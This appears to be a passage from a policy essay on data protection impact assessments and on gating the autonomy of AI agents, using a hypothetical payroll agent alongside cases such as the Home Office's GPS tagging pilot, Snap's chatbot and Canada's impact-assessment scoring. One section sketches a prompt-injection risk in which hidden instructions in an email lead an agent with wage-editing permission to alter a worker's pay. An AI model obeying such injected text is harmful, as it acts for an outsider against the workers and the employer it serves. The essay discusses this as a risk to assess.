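The form has one box for all this but gives each risk its own row, with columns for likelihood, severity and whether the risk is acceptable. Evidence about alternatives is also only an example of what a controller might provide. A careless controller could write that it had found no suitable alternative and move on to the risks. Giving each alternative its own row, with a column for evidence, would make it much easier to see when a controller had considered only one or tested none.

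The decision in Part 6 has a similar weakness. In the explainer, the EDPB says a controller may have to abandon the processing if its risks are unacceptable or if it fails any required test, including necessity. On the form, however, the option to approve the processing mentions only that the remaining risks are acceptable and that no national law requires consultation. Explaining the decision is optional. A gate for AI agents would have to require anyone approving an agent to state why a less autonomous one would not be enough.

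The consultation closed on 9 June 2026. A group of data protection officers from EU institutions took part because they expected the template to influence their own DPIAs (*Response to the Public Consultation of the European Data Protection Board*, 2026). The EDPB says that once the template is final, national authorities will either adopt it as their only template or make their own compatible with it. The EDPB did not mention a final version when it announced the results of its plenary meeting on 11 November, so the March text is probably still the latest.

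### The EDPS method behind the template

For the comparison of alternatives, the EDPB refers controllers to guidance from the EDPS, which the EDPS has condensed into eight steps. The first four concern necessity and the last four concern balancing:

1. Describe the measure.
2. Identify the rights it limits.
3. Define its objectives.
4. Choose an option that is effective and the least intrusive.
5. Assess how important the objective is and whether the measure meets it.
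6. Assess how many people the measure affects, what data it uses and for how long, and how much it reveals about private lives.
7. Weigh the two sides.
8. If the measure is disproportionate, add safeguards.

For the fourth step, the EDPS requires alternatives to be real and "sufficiently and comparably effective", so one that works slightly less well can still qualify. An alternative can also combine several measures. For example, the employer could not reject spot checks and swipe cards separately if the two together would stop most false clocking. Applying a measure to fewer people, in a smaller area or for a shorter time also counts as less intrusive.

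The Canadian judge in the rail yard case let the company reject alternatives because of their cost. The EDPS instead tells lawmakers to leave savings out when they compare alternatives and to consider them in the balancing. Under the EDPS method, the eight hours a month a clerk spends on approvals would not rule out the payroll agent with an approval step. The employer would have to argue in the balancing that saving this time justifies the extra risk to staff.

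This works well if the employer's aim is to pay correct wages by payday, but not if the only aim is to save clerks' time, because the alternatives then have to achieve that saving too. The EDPS wrote its method for laws, which are seldom passed only to save money, so a company that uses it has to deal with this problem itself.

The evidence also has to match the measure. The European Commission supported its proposal to collect airline passenger data with a figure of 14,000 offences per 100,000 inhabitants. The EDPS objected that this figure covered all crime, while the proposal targeted terrorism and serious transnational crime. A deployer would make the same mistake if it justified an agent's power to change wages with figures for the time the agent saves answering questions about holidays.

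### What the EDPS found in 79 finished DPIAs

The EDPS also supplies the most detailed evidence on the quality of finished DPIAs. It supervises the EU institutions, which have to write DPIAs under a separate regulation with the same minimum contents as the GDPR. In 2024 it asked 72 institutions for their two most recent DPIAs, or ten each from the Commission, the Council and the Parliament. It wanted only those in which the institution had decided not to consult it, and received 79. García Sánchez (2024), in *EDPS DPIA Survey 2024*, presented the preliminary results:

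| Finding | Number out of 79 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lacked the minimum content on necessity and proportionality | 15 | 19% |
| Fell short in assessing risks to people's rights and freedoms | 37 | 47% |
| Documented some input from the DPO | 45 | 57% |
| Documented the DPO's involvement in advising whether to consult the EDPS | 26 | 33% |
| Documented consultation with representatives of the people affected | 3 | 4% |

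About four in five DPIAs had at least the minimum on necessity and proportionality, which looks fairly good. Among the 15 that did not, the most common problem was examining necessity but leaving out the balancing. Nearly all the institutions therefore seem to have written something about necessity. But García Sánchez does not report how many compared their plan with a specific alternative, and none of the figures shows whether anyone had evidence that the alternative would have failed. The share of DPIAs that seriously tested necessity could be far below 81%.

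The institutions did worse on the risks to people's rights. Many relied too much on methods designed for information security, which mainly concern leaks and break-ins. An employer that did this might protect its payroll agent's password without considering what happens to a worker who loses a week's pay. Other institutions gave numerical scores without explaining how they had reached them, and some ignored risks they had already identified. One DPIA referred to "possible measures" without naming any.

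Involving DPOs was fruitful in several cases, but in others the institution ignored or overruled them. The low figure for consulting the people affected is more worrying for a necessity test, because those people may know of alternatives the controller has missed. For example, night-shift workers may well know a simpler way to stop false clocking than the office that buys the time clocks does.

García Sánchez found that the best DPIAs came from checklists with full instructions, examples and counterexamples, especially where the controller had to give reasons for each box it ticked. Spreadsheets produced worse ones. The EDPB's template only partly meets that standard. Controllers must give reasons in many places, but most of the instructions are in a separate document, which includes few worked examples.

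### An earlier survey and its gaps

EDPS (2020) carried out a similar survey when the duty was still new to the EU institutions. It received 40 replies, most from institutions that had not yet finished a DPIA, and 17 completed assessments, which ran from 5 to 55 pages. The EDPS doubted that five pages could be enough for an adequate assessment.

Several institutions had assessed security cameras on buildings along possible routes for political demonstrations. Almost none of them mentioned that the cameras might discourage people from protesting, although the EDPS had used this example in its guidance. Some instead listed the demonstrators as a security risk. These institutions were assessing the risk to themselves, but the law requires them to assess the risk to the people on camera. One DPO complained that colleagues saw data processing as "something ethereal" with no direct impact on anyone's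 life.

Institutions can also make mistakes when deciding whether they need a DPIA. One institution assessed its plan to follow up on staff health during the Covid-19 pandemic and ticked only one warning sign, sensitive data. It answered "no" on automated decisions, although symptoms might automatically have kept a worker out of the building. It also answered "no" on vulnerable people, although the records covered the health of household members, who could include children. Ticking either box would have given it two warning signs and probably a duty to write a DPIA.

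The survey contains little about systems that make decisions. The institutions cited sensitive data and large scale 26 times each as reasons for a DPIA, and new technology 25 times. They cited automated decisions with significant effects only once, and the institution that did so doubted that the effects were significant. So these DPIAs are weak evidence of how well an organisation would assess an agent that acts alone.

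Both samples also cover only EU institutions, which have DPOs and their own supervisor. According to the EDPS, the 2024 survey covered only administrative data and left out police and criminal justice work. Companies might do better or worse, but this is hard to check because the GDPR does not require them to publish their DPIAs. Even among the institutions, only eight said they had a policy of publishing theirs.

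### How often does a DPIA stop anything?

Few of the 242 DPIAs that the EU institutions had written since 2018 led to a consultation with the EDPS, but García Sánchez does not say how many. Several institutions told the EDPS that they had never consulted it because their safeguards had always reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The EDPS had not expected many consultations, but it had expected "definitely more than the ones received". The share of DPIAs that should have led to a consultation can't be worked out from the 79 it collected, because it asked only for cases without a consultation and does not report how many of the decisions not to consult were wrong.

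There seem to be no figures for how often a DPIA leads an organisation to abandon a project. An employer that drops a plan after its DPO objects may never finish the DPIA, and nobody outside will hear of it. Finished DPIAs therefore probably understate how many bad ideas the process stops. Some institutions told the EDPS that they write DPIAs even when they don't have to, to find a more privacy-friendly design. But finished DPIAs would look much the same if the process had never stopped anything, so the missing cases aren't evidence that it works.

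The most important gap for a gate is the lack of a record of rejected and amended plans. If a reviewer never refuses a proposal, the proposals may all be excellent or the reviewer may not be checking them properly, and only such a record would help to tell which. The EDPB's template includes a box for abandoning the processing, so authorities could start counting abandoned plans if they collected the forms.

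### Snap's chatbot

Between 2023 and 2024, the ICO investigated Snap's DPIA for My AI, a chatbot in the messaging app Snapchat that runs on OpenAI's GPT technology. Snap launched My AI for paying British subscribers in February 2023 and for all British users in April. In October the ICO issued a preliminary enforcement notice. Its provisional view was that Snap had not adequately assessed the risks before the launch, particularly to users aged 13 to 17. If the ICO had made the notice final, Snap might have had to withdraw My AI in Britain until it produced an adequate assessment.

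Snap revised its DPIA instead. In May 2024 the ICO closed the investigation, satisfied that the new assessment complied with the law and that Snap had put appropriate safeguards in place.

The threat of a ban evidently made Snap examine the risks more thoroughly. But by the time the ICO was satisfied, all British users, including teenagers, had been able to use the chatbot for about 13 months. The ICO's conclusion was about the quality of Snap's assessment, and it did not rule out less intrusive ways to offer a chatbot, such as limiting it to adults.

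If an authority can only demand a better document, a company has good reason to launch first and improve the document later. A gate would have to keep the product off the market until the document is adequate. This would have delayed Snap's launch by about a year if the ICO had worked at the same speed, but it would also have given Snap more reason to write a proper DPIA at the start.

### The Digital Omnibus

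In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to Article 35 in its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Each national authority now publishes a list of processing that requires a DPIA, and may publish another of processing that does not. The changes would replace these with common EU lists and add a common template and method for DPIAs.

According to the law firm Matheson's *EDPB adopts common DPIA template*, the EDPB would draw up the template and method, and the Commission would review them and adopt them in an implementing act. Organisations might then have to use the template. In spring 2026, while the EDPB's consultation was still open, Matheson thought it was unclear whether the final regulation would contain these changes. In November, Rijo still described the national lists as current law.

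For AI agents, the lists could matter more than the template. If the EU list covered any agent that can change people's pay or benefits without approval, a deployer could no longer decide that such an agent was too harmless to need a DPIA. If the exempt list covered routine payroll administration, our employer might not have to write one.

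## How do organisations pass the test without meeting it?

A common EU list might one day exempt our employer from writing a DPIA for its payroll agent. But an organisation that has to write one can fill in every box without considering whether it needs the system. This is gaming, which means satisfying the form of the test while avoiding the question it is meant to answer. The table lists eight manoeuvres that have this effect, whether or not anyone intends it.

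| Manoeuvre | What it defeats | With the payroll agent |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the aim to fit the measure | Legitimate aim, and necessity with it | The aim is "to correct wages without human review", or "to assist staff" |
| Comparing it with nothing, or with something implausible | Necessity | The employer counts the 56 hours saved since clerks did the work by hand, instead of the 8 saved by dropping the approval step |
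| Assuming effectiveness | Suitability | The only evidence of accuracy is the supplier's brochure |
| Declaring the risk low | The whole test | Payroll is "routine administration", so nobody writes a DPIA |
| Assessing after launch | Necessity | The employer looks for alternatives once the payroll clerks have left |
| Calling it a pilot | Balancing | The agent docks real wages in a "trial" with no end date |
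| Splitting the system into parts | Balancing, and sometimes the duty to assess | One assessment covers reading emails, another covers changing wages |
| Crediting safeguards that are not in place | Balancing | The employer counts a £50 limit that nobody has switched on |

### An aim that only one measure fits

American federal agencies must study the environmental impact of major projects and compare those projects with reasonable alternatives. In 1989 the city of Marion, Illinois, asked the Army Corps of Engineers for permission to dam a stream to create a reservoir. The Corps defined the project's purpose as supplying water to both the city and its neighbours from a single source, which ruled out using two smaller sources, however cheap or harmless they were. According to ELR's case summary, *Simmons v. Corps of Eng'rs* (1997), a federal appeals court held that the Corps had broken the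 law by failing to consider reasonable alternatives to a single source. The judges objected that an agency could avoid any comparison by defining its purpose this narrowly. Kmart's aim of checking customers against its own database was too narrow in the same way.

An aim can also be too broad. If the aim is "to assist staff", no narrower agent would serve it as well, so there are no alternatives to compare, just as with the Corps's single source. The ICO lists such purposes as a risk but has not made a rule against them, because its report on agents is early thinking and not formal guidance, as Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* points out.

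One rule blocks both versions. The applicant must state the aim as a measurable result, without mentioning the technology or its autonomy, and name at least two different ways to achieve it. An aim such as "correct wages by payday" passes. An applicant who cannot think of a second way has probably written the method into the aim, or stated the aim too vaguely for anyone to tell what would achieve it.

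### An ankle tag compared with detention

In June 2022 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, began piloting GPS ankle tags on asylum seekers who had arrived by what it called unnecessary and dangerous routes, such as small boats. It planned to tag up to 600 people and compare them with 600 others. The campaign group Privacy International says in *GPS tagging of migrants UNLAWFUL, UK authority finds after PI complaint* that it complained that August. On 1 March 2024 the ICO (2024) announced an enforcement notice against the Home Office for failing to assess the intrusion properly.

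The Home Office wrote in its DPIA that it had identified no option other than detention for controlling how many people absconded. An ankle tag looks mild compared with detention, but the Immigration Act, which permits the tags, also lets the Home Office require people on bail to report regularly to an official or accept conditions on where they live. Both would usually be less intrusive than tracking someone all day. The ICO found that the Home Office should have listed the options it had considered and explained why it rejected each one, though it did not rule that either alternative would have worked.

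EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, proposed a good safeguard when the EDPS was drafting its guidelines on proportionality. Before a new measure could pass, lawmakers would have to check whether an existing measure is enforced and whether extending it would solve the problem. They would credit the new measure only with what it adds. Under this rule, the Home Office would have needed to know how many people abscond while reporting regularly, and whether more frequent reporting would lower that number.

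An organisation can make almost any new measure look necessary by running the current one badly. If an employer has one overworked clerk approve every wage change, approvals will be slow, and an agent that works without them will look far better than it should. A fair test would compare the agent with an approval step that has enough staff.

### Uncertain benefits and uncertain harms

In its DPIA, the Home Office counted a speculative benefit of tagging, then defended leaving out harms on the grounds that they were speculative. It claimed, without evidence, that tagging might also help to disrupt criminal networks such as people traffickers. When the ICO listed omitted harms, including stigma and the mistaken tagging of a vulnerable person, the Home Office objected that these were "more speculative, contingent and more remote" than the risks an assessment usually covers. The ICO strongly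 disagreed.

The Home Office's main claim, that tags reduce absconding, deserves more leniency because the pilot was meant to test it, but the pilot's design had a weakness. The Home Office described the choice of whom to tag as effectively random, but some people in the comparison group had avoided a tag because of an individual assessment. If officials exempted people in poor health, for example, the two groups may have differed in how likely they were to abscond, and a lower rate among tagged people would be weaker evidence that tags reduce absconding. The ICO found that the Home Office had not explained the selection well enough.

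The remedy is to require the same standard of evidence for benefits and harms, and to make the applicant state before any trial which result would count as failure. A supplier's accuracy figure from other companies would not be enough for the payroll agent, because it is weak evidence of how well the agent handles this employer's shift allowances.

### Avoiding the assessment or writing it late

The Home Office wrote a DPIA before the pilot, but later admitted to the ICO that it had initially thought the law did not require one. The ICO found that the pilot clearly fell under one of the GDPR's three categories that require a DPIA, automated evaluation that leads to decisions with legal effects, and also matched at least three of the ICO's ten examples of high-risk processing. The Home Office had also concluded, without giving a basis, that the data would not "mostly" concern vulnerable people.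 Its screening guidance set a high bar, such as requiring medical evidence that a tag would cause serious harm. The ICO pointed to the asylum seekers' journeys, their level of English and the Home Office's power over them as reasons they might be vulnerable.

The people who want to launch a system should not decide whether it is harmless. A fixed list of triggers, like the one proposed in the EU, would help, and applicants who claim an exemption should have to give written reasons that someone else checks. But these requirements still have to be enforced. Canada requires its federal agencies to assess their automated decision systems, and the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, discussed below, notes doubts about how often they do so.

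According to the ICO's *Reprimand* (2024), Chelmer Valley High School in Essex, which has about 1,200 pupils, began using facial recognition for canteen payments in March 2023 but did not complete its DPIA until November. It had not asked its data protection officer for advice or consulted parents and pupils. It assumed pupils consented unless their parents had opted out. This is not valid consent, and most pupils were old enough to decide for themselves. The ICO believed the data protection officer would have spotted many of these problems before the launch.

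By November the school had been scanning faces for eight months. Going back to another way of paying would have meant replacing a working system, which made the alternatives less attractive whatever their merits. The late DPIA was also weak on the most important question, and the ICO recommended that the school use it to consider thoroughly whether cashless catering was necessary and proportionate. The school received a reprimand and no fine.

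Chelmer Valley had used fingerprints in the canteen since 2016, so facial recognition may have looked like an upgrade rather than a new system. This mistake will be easier to make with AI agents. Suppose our employer gets approval for an agent that answers questions about holidays. A year later, the supplier adds a tool for correcting wages, and an administrator switches it on.

A gate can prevent this if each approval lists the agent's permissions and approval settings by name, and the software that controls access blocks anything not on the list. The ICO recommended that the school carry out a DPIA whenever it changes the nature, scope, context or purposes of high-risk processing. That is the right policy, but somebody has to remember it, whereas a technical block works even if everyone forgets.

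### What a pilot excuses

The Home Office's DPIA included a question about whether the public benefits sufficiently balanced the risk to individuals. The Home Office answered that "GPS expansion is still a Pilot" and that it would weigh the risks against the benefits if it decided on a wider rollout. The ICO accepted that a pilot can go ahead with less evidence, but still required a detailed risk assessment because the people in the pilot would face the risks.

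A pilot exists to measure how well something works, E(m) in the earlier notation, so nobody can demand a precise figure in advance. But the burden, B(m), falls on the participants from the first day. The Court of Appeal made a similar point about the facial recognition trial in South Wales.

The Home Office extended its pilot from 12 to 18 months and ended it in December 2023. The ICO issued its notice two months later. The notice applied to the data that the Home Office still held, but it was too late to prevent anyone in the pilot from being fitted with an ankle tag. A court challenge had already led the Home Office to stop including people whose asylum claims it considered inadmissible.

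A deployment should therefore count as a pilot only if it has a cap on participants, a comparison with the strongest alternative, a result that would end it, and a date on which the permissions expire unless someone renews them. The Home Office could not test an ankle tag without putting it on someone, but an employer can have the payroll agent correct a copy of the wage ledger for a month while clerks correct the real one. An employer that skips this stage and lets the agent dock real wages should have to explain what it needed to learn that a test on the copy could not have shown.

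### Parts that look harmless alone

Clear cases of a controller dividing a system to avoid scrutiny are hard to find in data protection law, perhaps because each part looks complete to whoever reviews it. The Home Office made a related mistake in the tagging case. It argued that location data would not reveal sensitive information because it had ruled out using the data to infer any. The ICO answered that staff would read the data alongside information about the places people visited. If someone goes to a religious building every week on the day of worship, the combination reveals their religion, even if the Home Office has no interest in it.

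The danger of an agent often lies in a combination of permissions, which separate assessments can miss. If the payroll agent reads incoming emails, it is exposed to hidden instructions, but these do limited damage if it can only write summaries. Letting it change wages is fairly safe if it sees only clock records. With both permissions, it could let a stranger alter someone's pay by sending an email, yet two separate assessments could rate each permission as low risk. Splitting the assessment can also keep a project below the threshold for a DPIA, because each part may show only one of the regulators' warning signs when the whole project shows two.

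Testing each added permission separately, as suggested earlier, does not create this problem if the reviewer measures the right thing. Let S be the set of permissions the agent already has, and x the new one. The burden to assess is

B(S ∪ {x}) − B(S),

which includes whatever x makes possible in combination with S. The burden of x alone, B({x}), leaves those effects out. If the reviewer uses the first measure every time, the increments add up to the burden of the whole agent, and the employer gains nothing by splitting it.

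Checking permissions in combination takes a lot of work, because ten permissions form 45 pairs and some attacks need three permissions. A reviewer could start with pairs in which one permission lets the agent read private data or text from outsiders and the other lets it send, pay or delete.

Combining separate needs can also distort the test. The Corps treated the water needs of a city and its neighbours as one problem, which left a large reservoir as the only option. To prevent this, the reviewer, rather than the applicant, should decide what counts as one system.

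### Safeguards on paper

After a 2011 privacy case, the US Federal Trade Commission required Google to submit regular outside assessments of its privacy programme. The legal scholar Ari Waldman examined a redacted copy of the first report. The assessor concluded that Google's privacy controls were working well enough, but the evidence it cited was Google's own description of the programme.

The Home Office made a different mistake. It left two safeguards out of its DPIA, so nobody could have taken them into account when deciding whether the intrusion was acceptable. It told the ICO about both: a document governing who could see the location data, and staff who explained the tags to people in person. The ICO accepted that these explanations would have helped some people understand how the Home Office would use their data.

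A reviewer should count a safeguard only after seeing it work on the system that will go live. To test the £50 limit, the reviewer would tell the agent to deduct £60 and check that the payroll system blocks it. An approval step is harder to check, because the clerk may approve nearly everything. The reviewer could slip some wrong deductions into the queue and count how many the clerk stops.

### Bad faith or lack of skill?

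None of these cases proves an intention to cheat. Chelmer Valley's data protection officer sent the late DPIA to the ICO and confirmed that no earlier one existed, which suggests that the officer, at least, was not trying to hide the failure. The school did not reply when the ICO invited it to explain, so it is unclear whether it did not know about the duty or put it off during a busy term.

Lack of skill is a less convincing explanation for the Home Office. It has its own data protection office, which reviewed the DPIA before the pilot began. The ICO gave it detailed comments, then a report in July 2023 and a draft enforcement notice that September. In October the Home Office sent back a revised DPIA, but had not updated its guidance for staff or its procedure for access to the location data. An organisation that repeats a fault after an expert has pointed it out can hardly claim ignorance.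 The Home Office may still have been short of staff, or may sincerely have thought the ICO was wrong. *Home Office asylum seeker ankle tag-monitoring pilot 'highly intrusive', watchdog finds* (Trendall, 2024) reports that it rejected the ICO's decision.

The direction of the mistakes is another clue. An assessor who lacks skill should sometimes overstate a risk or understate the system's benefits. If every error favours the launch, a motive is more likely, although honest optimism could produce the same pattern. Early drafts would be better evidence, since an alternative that appears in one draft and disappears from the next is hard to explain as an oversight. Neither ICO decision describes anything like this.

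An application without a real alternative fails, and reviewers don't have to establish why it lacks one before refusing it. The applicant's intent affects what happens next, because an unskilled applicant needs a worked example and another attempt, while one that knew better should face a penalty.

### Why assessments become rituals

Research on organisations suggests that assessments can become empty without anyone deciding to cheat. *The Audit Society* (1997), by the accounting scholar Michael Power, describes how auditing spread beyond company accounts to hospitals, teaching and the environment from the early 1980s. Power argues that auditors often cannot inspect the work itself, so they inspect the organisation's system for controlling it. Organisations respond by producing the records that auditors need. In the same way, a reviewer might confirm that our employer has a procedure for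 wrong deductions without finding out whether it catches any.

Waldman found something similar in interviews and surveys of privacy professionals. In Axios' *The privacy smokescreen* (2019), Waldman lists impact assessments, privacy policies, training and audits as measures that can look like systems but are "really just window dressing". Privacy law is often vague, so companies' lawyers and privacy staff decide what it requires in practice, and some reduce it to checklists and the risk of a fine. A former Google employee recalled a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead".

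Selbst (2021), in *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, applies this research to assessments of algorithms. Regulators have to rely on the firm because only the firm knows its system well enough to assess it. They also have to leave the questions fairly open because systems differ. This gives the firm room to interpret its duties to suit its business. Selbst adds that practitioners of social impact assessment have seen companies write assessments that barely meet the regulator's minimum. Outside assessors may not solve this, since they depend on the industry for income.

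These works explain how assessments become empty better than they show how often this happens. Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, discusses the criticism that his book *The Audit Society* "sampled on the dependent variable", meaning that it chose cases by their outcome. Waldman interviewed a small group, recruited largely through conferences and contacts. The cases in this section are also skewed towards failures, because most come from regulators and courts that had already found fault.

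The counter-rules could become formalities too. An applicant who must name two alternatives can name two bad ones, and a reviewer with a long checklist may stop thinking about the agent. Rules are hardest to satisfy only on paper when someone can check them on the running system, for example by confirming that a deduction is blocked or a permission has expired.

### The defence of self-assessment

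Another expert quoted by Axios was less pessimistic than Waldman, calling it "a false conclusion" to say that assessments are not working. In interviews, the legal scholars Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan also found that companies take privacy more seriously when it becomes part of their ordinary management of business risk, the process Waldman distrusts. But they interviewed privacy officers whom their peers regarded as leaders, so their sample probably leans the other way, towards optimism.

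Selbst argues that an assessment might make a firm consider harms early enough to change the design, but expects the firm's incentives to make this difficult in the short term. The assessment might also leave a record that regulators and lawmakers can use later, even if not every firm complies fully.

Chelmer Valley obtained opt-in consent from its pupils around the time it finally wrote a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), and Snap added safeguards to its chatbot while revising one. But the regulator was already investigating Snap, and that pressure may have mattered more than the document. There seems to be no study that compares similar projects with and without an assessment, which would be needed to show that writing one changes designs.

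There is stronger evidence that keeping a record is useful. The ICO learned about Chelmer Valley because the data protection officer sent it the late DPIA. In the tagging case, it based its findings on the Home Office's own documents and did not have to prove that anyone had come to harm. The ICO (2024) also formally warned the Home Office that it would probably break the law again if it used the same or similar documents for future tagging. Without a duty to write such documents, the ICO would have had much less evidence.

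The record had limits, however. The ICO took it up after an outside complaint and expressed no view on whether the tagging was otherwise lawful. The Home Office could in principle meet the ICO's objections by improving the document without changing the tagging. A record can constrain the system itself only if it contains claims that someone can test. "Appropriate human oversight is in place" is too vague to test. If our employer writes that a clerk approves every deduction above £50, anyone with access to the payroll logs can check whether that is true.

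## Which legal gates already work this way, and how often do they refuse?

In the tagging case, a better document might have satisfied the ICO. Under other laws, the assessment's result limits what an organisation may do. In Canada, a questionnaire score determines whether a human must make the final decision. In the EU, police need permission from a judge or an independent authority before using live facial recognition. Both are examples of such a gate, though neither was designed for AI agents.

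### Canada: a score that fixes human involvement

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to federal departments that use software to make administrative decisions or to help officials make them. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that the rules apply even if an officer makes the final decision.

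Before a system goes live, the department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) and publish the results. The current questionnaire, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. If R is the risk score and M the mitigation score, the final score S is

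S = R if M < 0.8 × 77, and S = 0.85 × R if M ≥ 0.8 × 77.

S as a percentage of 169 gives one of four impact levels:

| Level | Score | Who may decide | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | The system alone | Nobody |
| II | 26–50% | The system alone | Nobody |
| III | 51–75% | A human makes the final decision | The head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | A human makes the final decision | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

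The last two columns follow the directive's 2023 text. The government amended the directive in June 2025, partly to strengthen senior officials' accountability (Government of Canada, *Progress on AI in government*), so the approval rules may now be stricter.

This is the closest existing rule to a gate on autonomy, because the assessment determines how much the system may do alone. It also addresses two of the problems described earlier. Departments must complete the AIA at the start of the design phase and again before launch, so they can't delay it until the system is running. They must also update it when the system's functions or scope change.

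The scoring is less convincing. A system with a risk score of 95, or 56% of the maximum, is Level III, so a human must make each final decision. If the department earns 62 mitigation points, the score falls to about 81, or 48%, and the system may decide alone. With 61 points, the department gets no deduction. The mitigation questions cover things like consultation, data quality, audit trails and the appeals process. These are useful, but an audit trail doesn't stop a wrong decision before it takes effect, and catching such decisions beforehand is the main reason to have a human make them.

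Departments that don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about mitigation, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. It is lenient for questions about risk, because a department that has never investigated a risk may score lower than one that has. Serco lost its case because it could not show that cards were inadequate, whereas a similar lack of evidence could help the applicant under the Canadian scoring.

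The score also measures impact and barely reflects necessity. Departments give their reasons for automation in the questionnaire, but a low-risk system that nobody needs would still receive Level I and could go ahead. No score leads to a refusal. A department can be told to keep a human in charge, but only the officials or ministers who approve Level III and IV systems could stop a system from being deployed.

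### How well do Canadian departments comply?

Compliance began slowly. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cites a newspaper report that departments had submitted only one AIA by then, from the Treasury Board itself.

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada had published seven Algorithmic Impact Assessments (AIAs) by December 2023, according to *CIMM* (2023), its reply to a parliamentary question. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that the department accounts for nearly half of all published AIAs. If the two counts describe roughly the same period, the whole federal government had published only about fifteen. That seems few, but nobody can calculate a compliance rate without a complete list of the systems that needed an AIA. The directive also exempts some older systems.

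People interviewed by the World Privacy Forum said that IT departments often ran the early assessments and may have lacked the expertise to judge effects on people's rights. The assessments improved when lawyers and subject specialists took part. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists the release date of AIAs among the challenges and risks.

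Like finished DPIAs, published AIAs can't show how often the process stops a project, because a department has to publish results only for a system it is about to launch.

### Live facial recognition in the EU

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans police from identifying people in public places in real time with biometric systems such as facial recognition, subject to narrow exceptions. The text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, sets out a sequence that resembles the proportionality test. Police who want to use an exception need all of the following:

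1. A national law that permits such use, since each member state may keep the full ban.
2. One of three aims: finding certain victims or missing persons, preventing a serious threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locating a suspect in a listed crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.
3. A fundamental rights impact assessment and an entry in an EU database.
4. Permission from a judge or an independent authority whose decision is binding.

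The judge or authority may agree only if objective evidence or clear indications show that the use is necessary and proportionate. The permission must cover no more time, space or people than strictly necessary. The decision-maker weighs the harm that would occur without the system against the consequences for everyone's rights if police use it, considering the seriousness, probability and scale of each. In urgent cases the police may start first, but must apply for permission within 24 hours. If permission is refused, they must stop at once and delete the data and results.

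London's police could not run their current deployments under these rules, because their own officers authorise the cameras and their watchlists hold thousands of names. Article 5 allows the technology only to confirm the identity of a specifically targeted person.

Article 5 will also produce the kind of record that DPIAs lack. National authorities must report each year how many requests judges and independent authorities decided, and the results, and the European Commission must publish annual reports based on this data. It is too early to calculate a refusal rate. The ban has applied since February 2025, but the Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) notes that the enforcement rules apply only from 2 August 2026 and that member states still had little practical experience.

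Sweden has used the exceptions since 1 July 2026. The Swedish parliament's announcement, *Police may use AI for real-time facial recognition*, says that police need a permit from a prosecutor or a court. The prosecutor's role could be controversial, because the EU's Court of Justice held in a 2021 case from Estonia that a prosecutor who directs an investigation is not independent enough to authorise access to telephone records. By the same reasoning, a manager whose budget depends on an agent replacing clerks should not approve that agent.

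A strict gate also gives organisations a reason to argue that it doesn't apply to them. EDRi's *Legal analysis* contends that Hungary's new biometric surveillance laws violate the ban in Article 5 of the AI Act. That ban covers only "real-time" identification, so a police force could claim to be outside it by comparing the pictures a little later. Under the Act, short delays still count as real time, but someone has to decide how short a delay must be.

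### Article 27: an assessment without a decision

Article 27 of the AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment for a much wider range of systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, the requirement applies to public bodies and private providers of public services that deploy most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. It also applies to anyone who uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Our employer is a private company, so it would not have to do an assessment for its payroll agent even if the agent counted as high-risk.

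The deployer must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, who is likely to be affected, the risks to them, the human oversight, and what it will do if something goes wrong. It does not have to explain why it needs the system or whether a less intrusive one would work. It then sends the results to the market surveillance authority but does not need the authority's approval. This is less demanding than a DPIA, which has to address necessity.

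A deployer can still decide against using an AI system. Gill-Pedro, a legal scholar at Lund University, argues that when a public authority makes that decision, it falls outside the scope of EU law, as does a decision to carry out a deeper assessment than Article 27 requires. On this view, a supplier could not use internal market rules to challenge a city council that declined to buy an agent after examining it and finding a simpler alternative.

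Article 27 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027. This law, which is separate from the proposed changes to DPIAs, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It also lets deployers refer to their DPIA, or copy parts of it, in their Article 27 assessment.

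The high-risk rules will generally not apply to systems put on the market before December 2027 unless their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This gives deployers a reason to buy early. The exemption is a bigger problem for agents, because a deployer can often give an agent more autonomy by changing a setting, and it is unclear whether that would count as a significant design change.

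Police who want to use live facial recognition can't wait until 2027 to complete the assessment, because Article 5 makes it a condition of permission. Swedish police must complete one before their first use, according to Biometric Update's *Sweden authorizes police use of live facial recognition*.

### When is an automated decision "necessary"?

Article 22 of the GDPR comes closest to applying the necessity step to autonomy itself. It prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless the decision is necessary for a contract with that person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must be able to give their point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

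In guidelines adopted in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities interpret "necessary" narrowly. An automated decision is not necessary for a contract if an effective and less intrusive means would achieve the same goal. They give the example of an employer who receives tens of thousands of applications for one job. Automated screening might pass the test there, because the employer may have no practical way to remove the irrelevant applications by hand.

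Our employer would probably rely on its employment contracts, which oblige it to pay workers correctly. But letting the agent dock pay without approval is not necessary to perform those contracts if an agent with an approval step pays the same wages by the same payday. Consent wouldn't help much, since workers can't easily refuse. So Article 22 may already forbid the employer's most autonomous setting, at least for deductions large enough to affect someone significantly.

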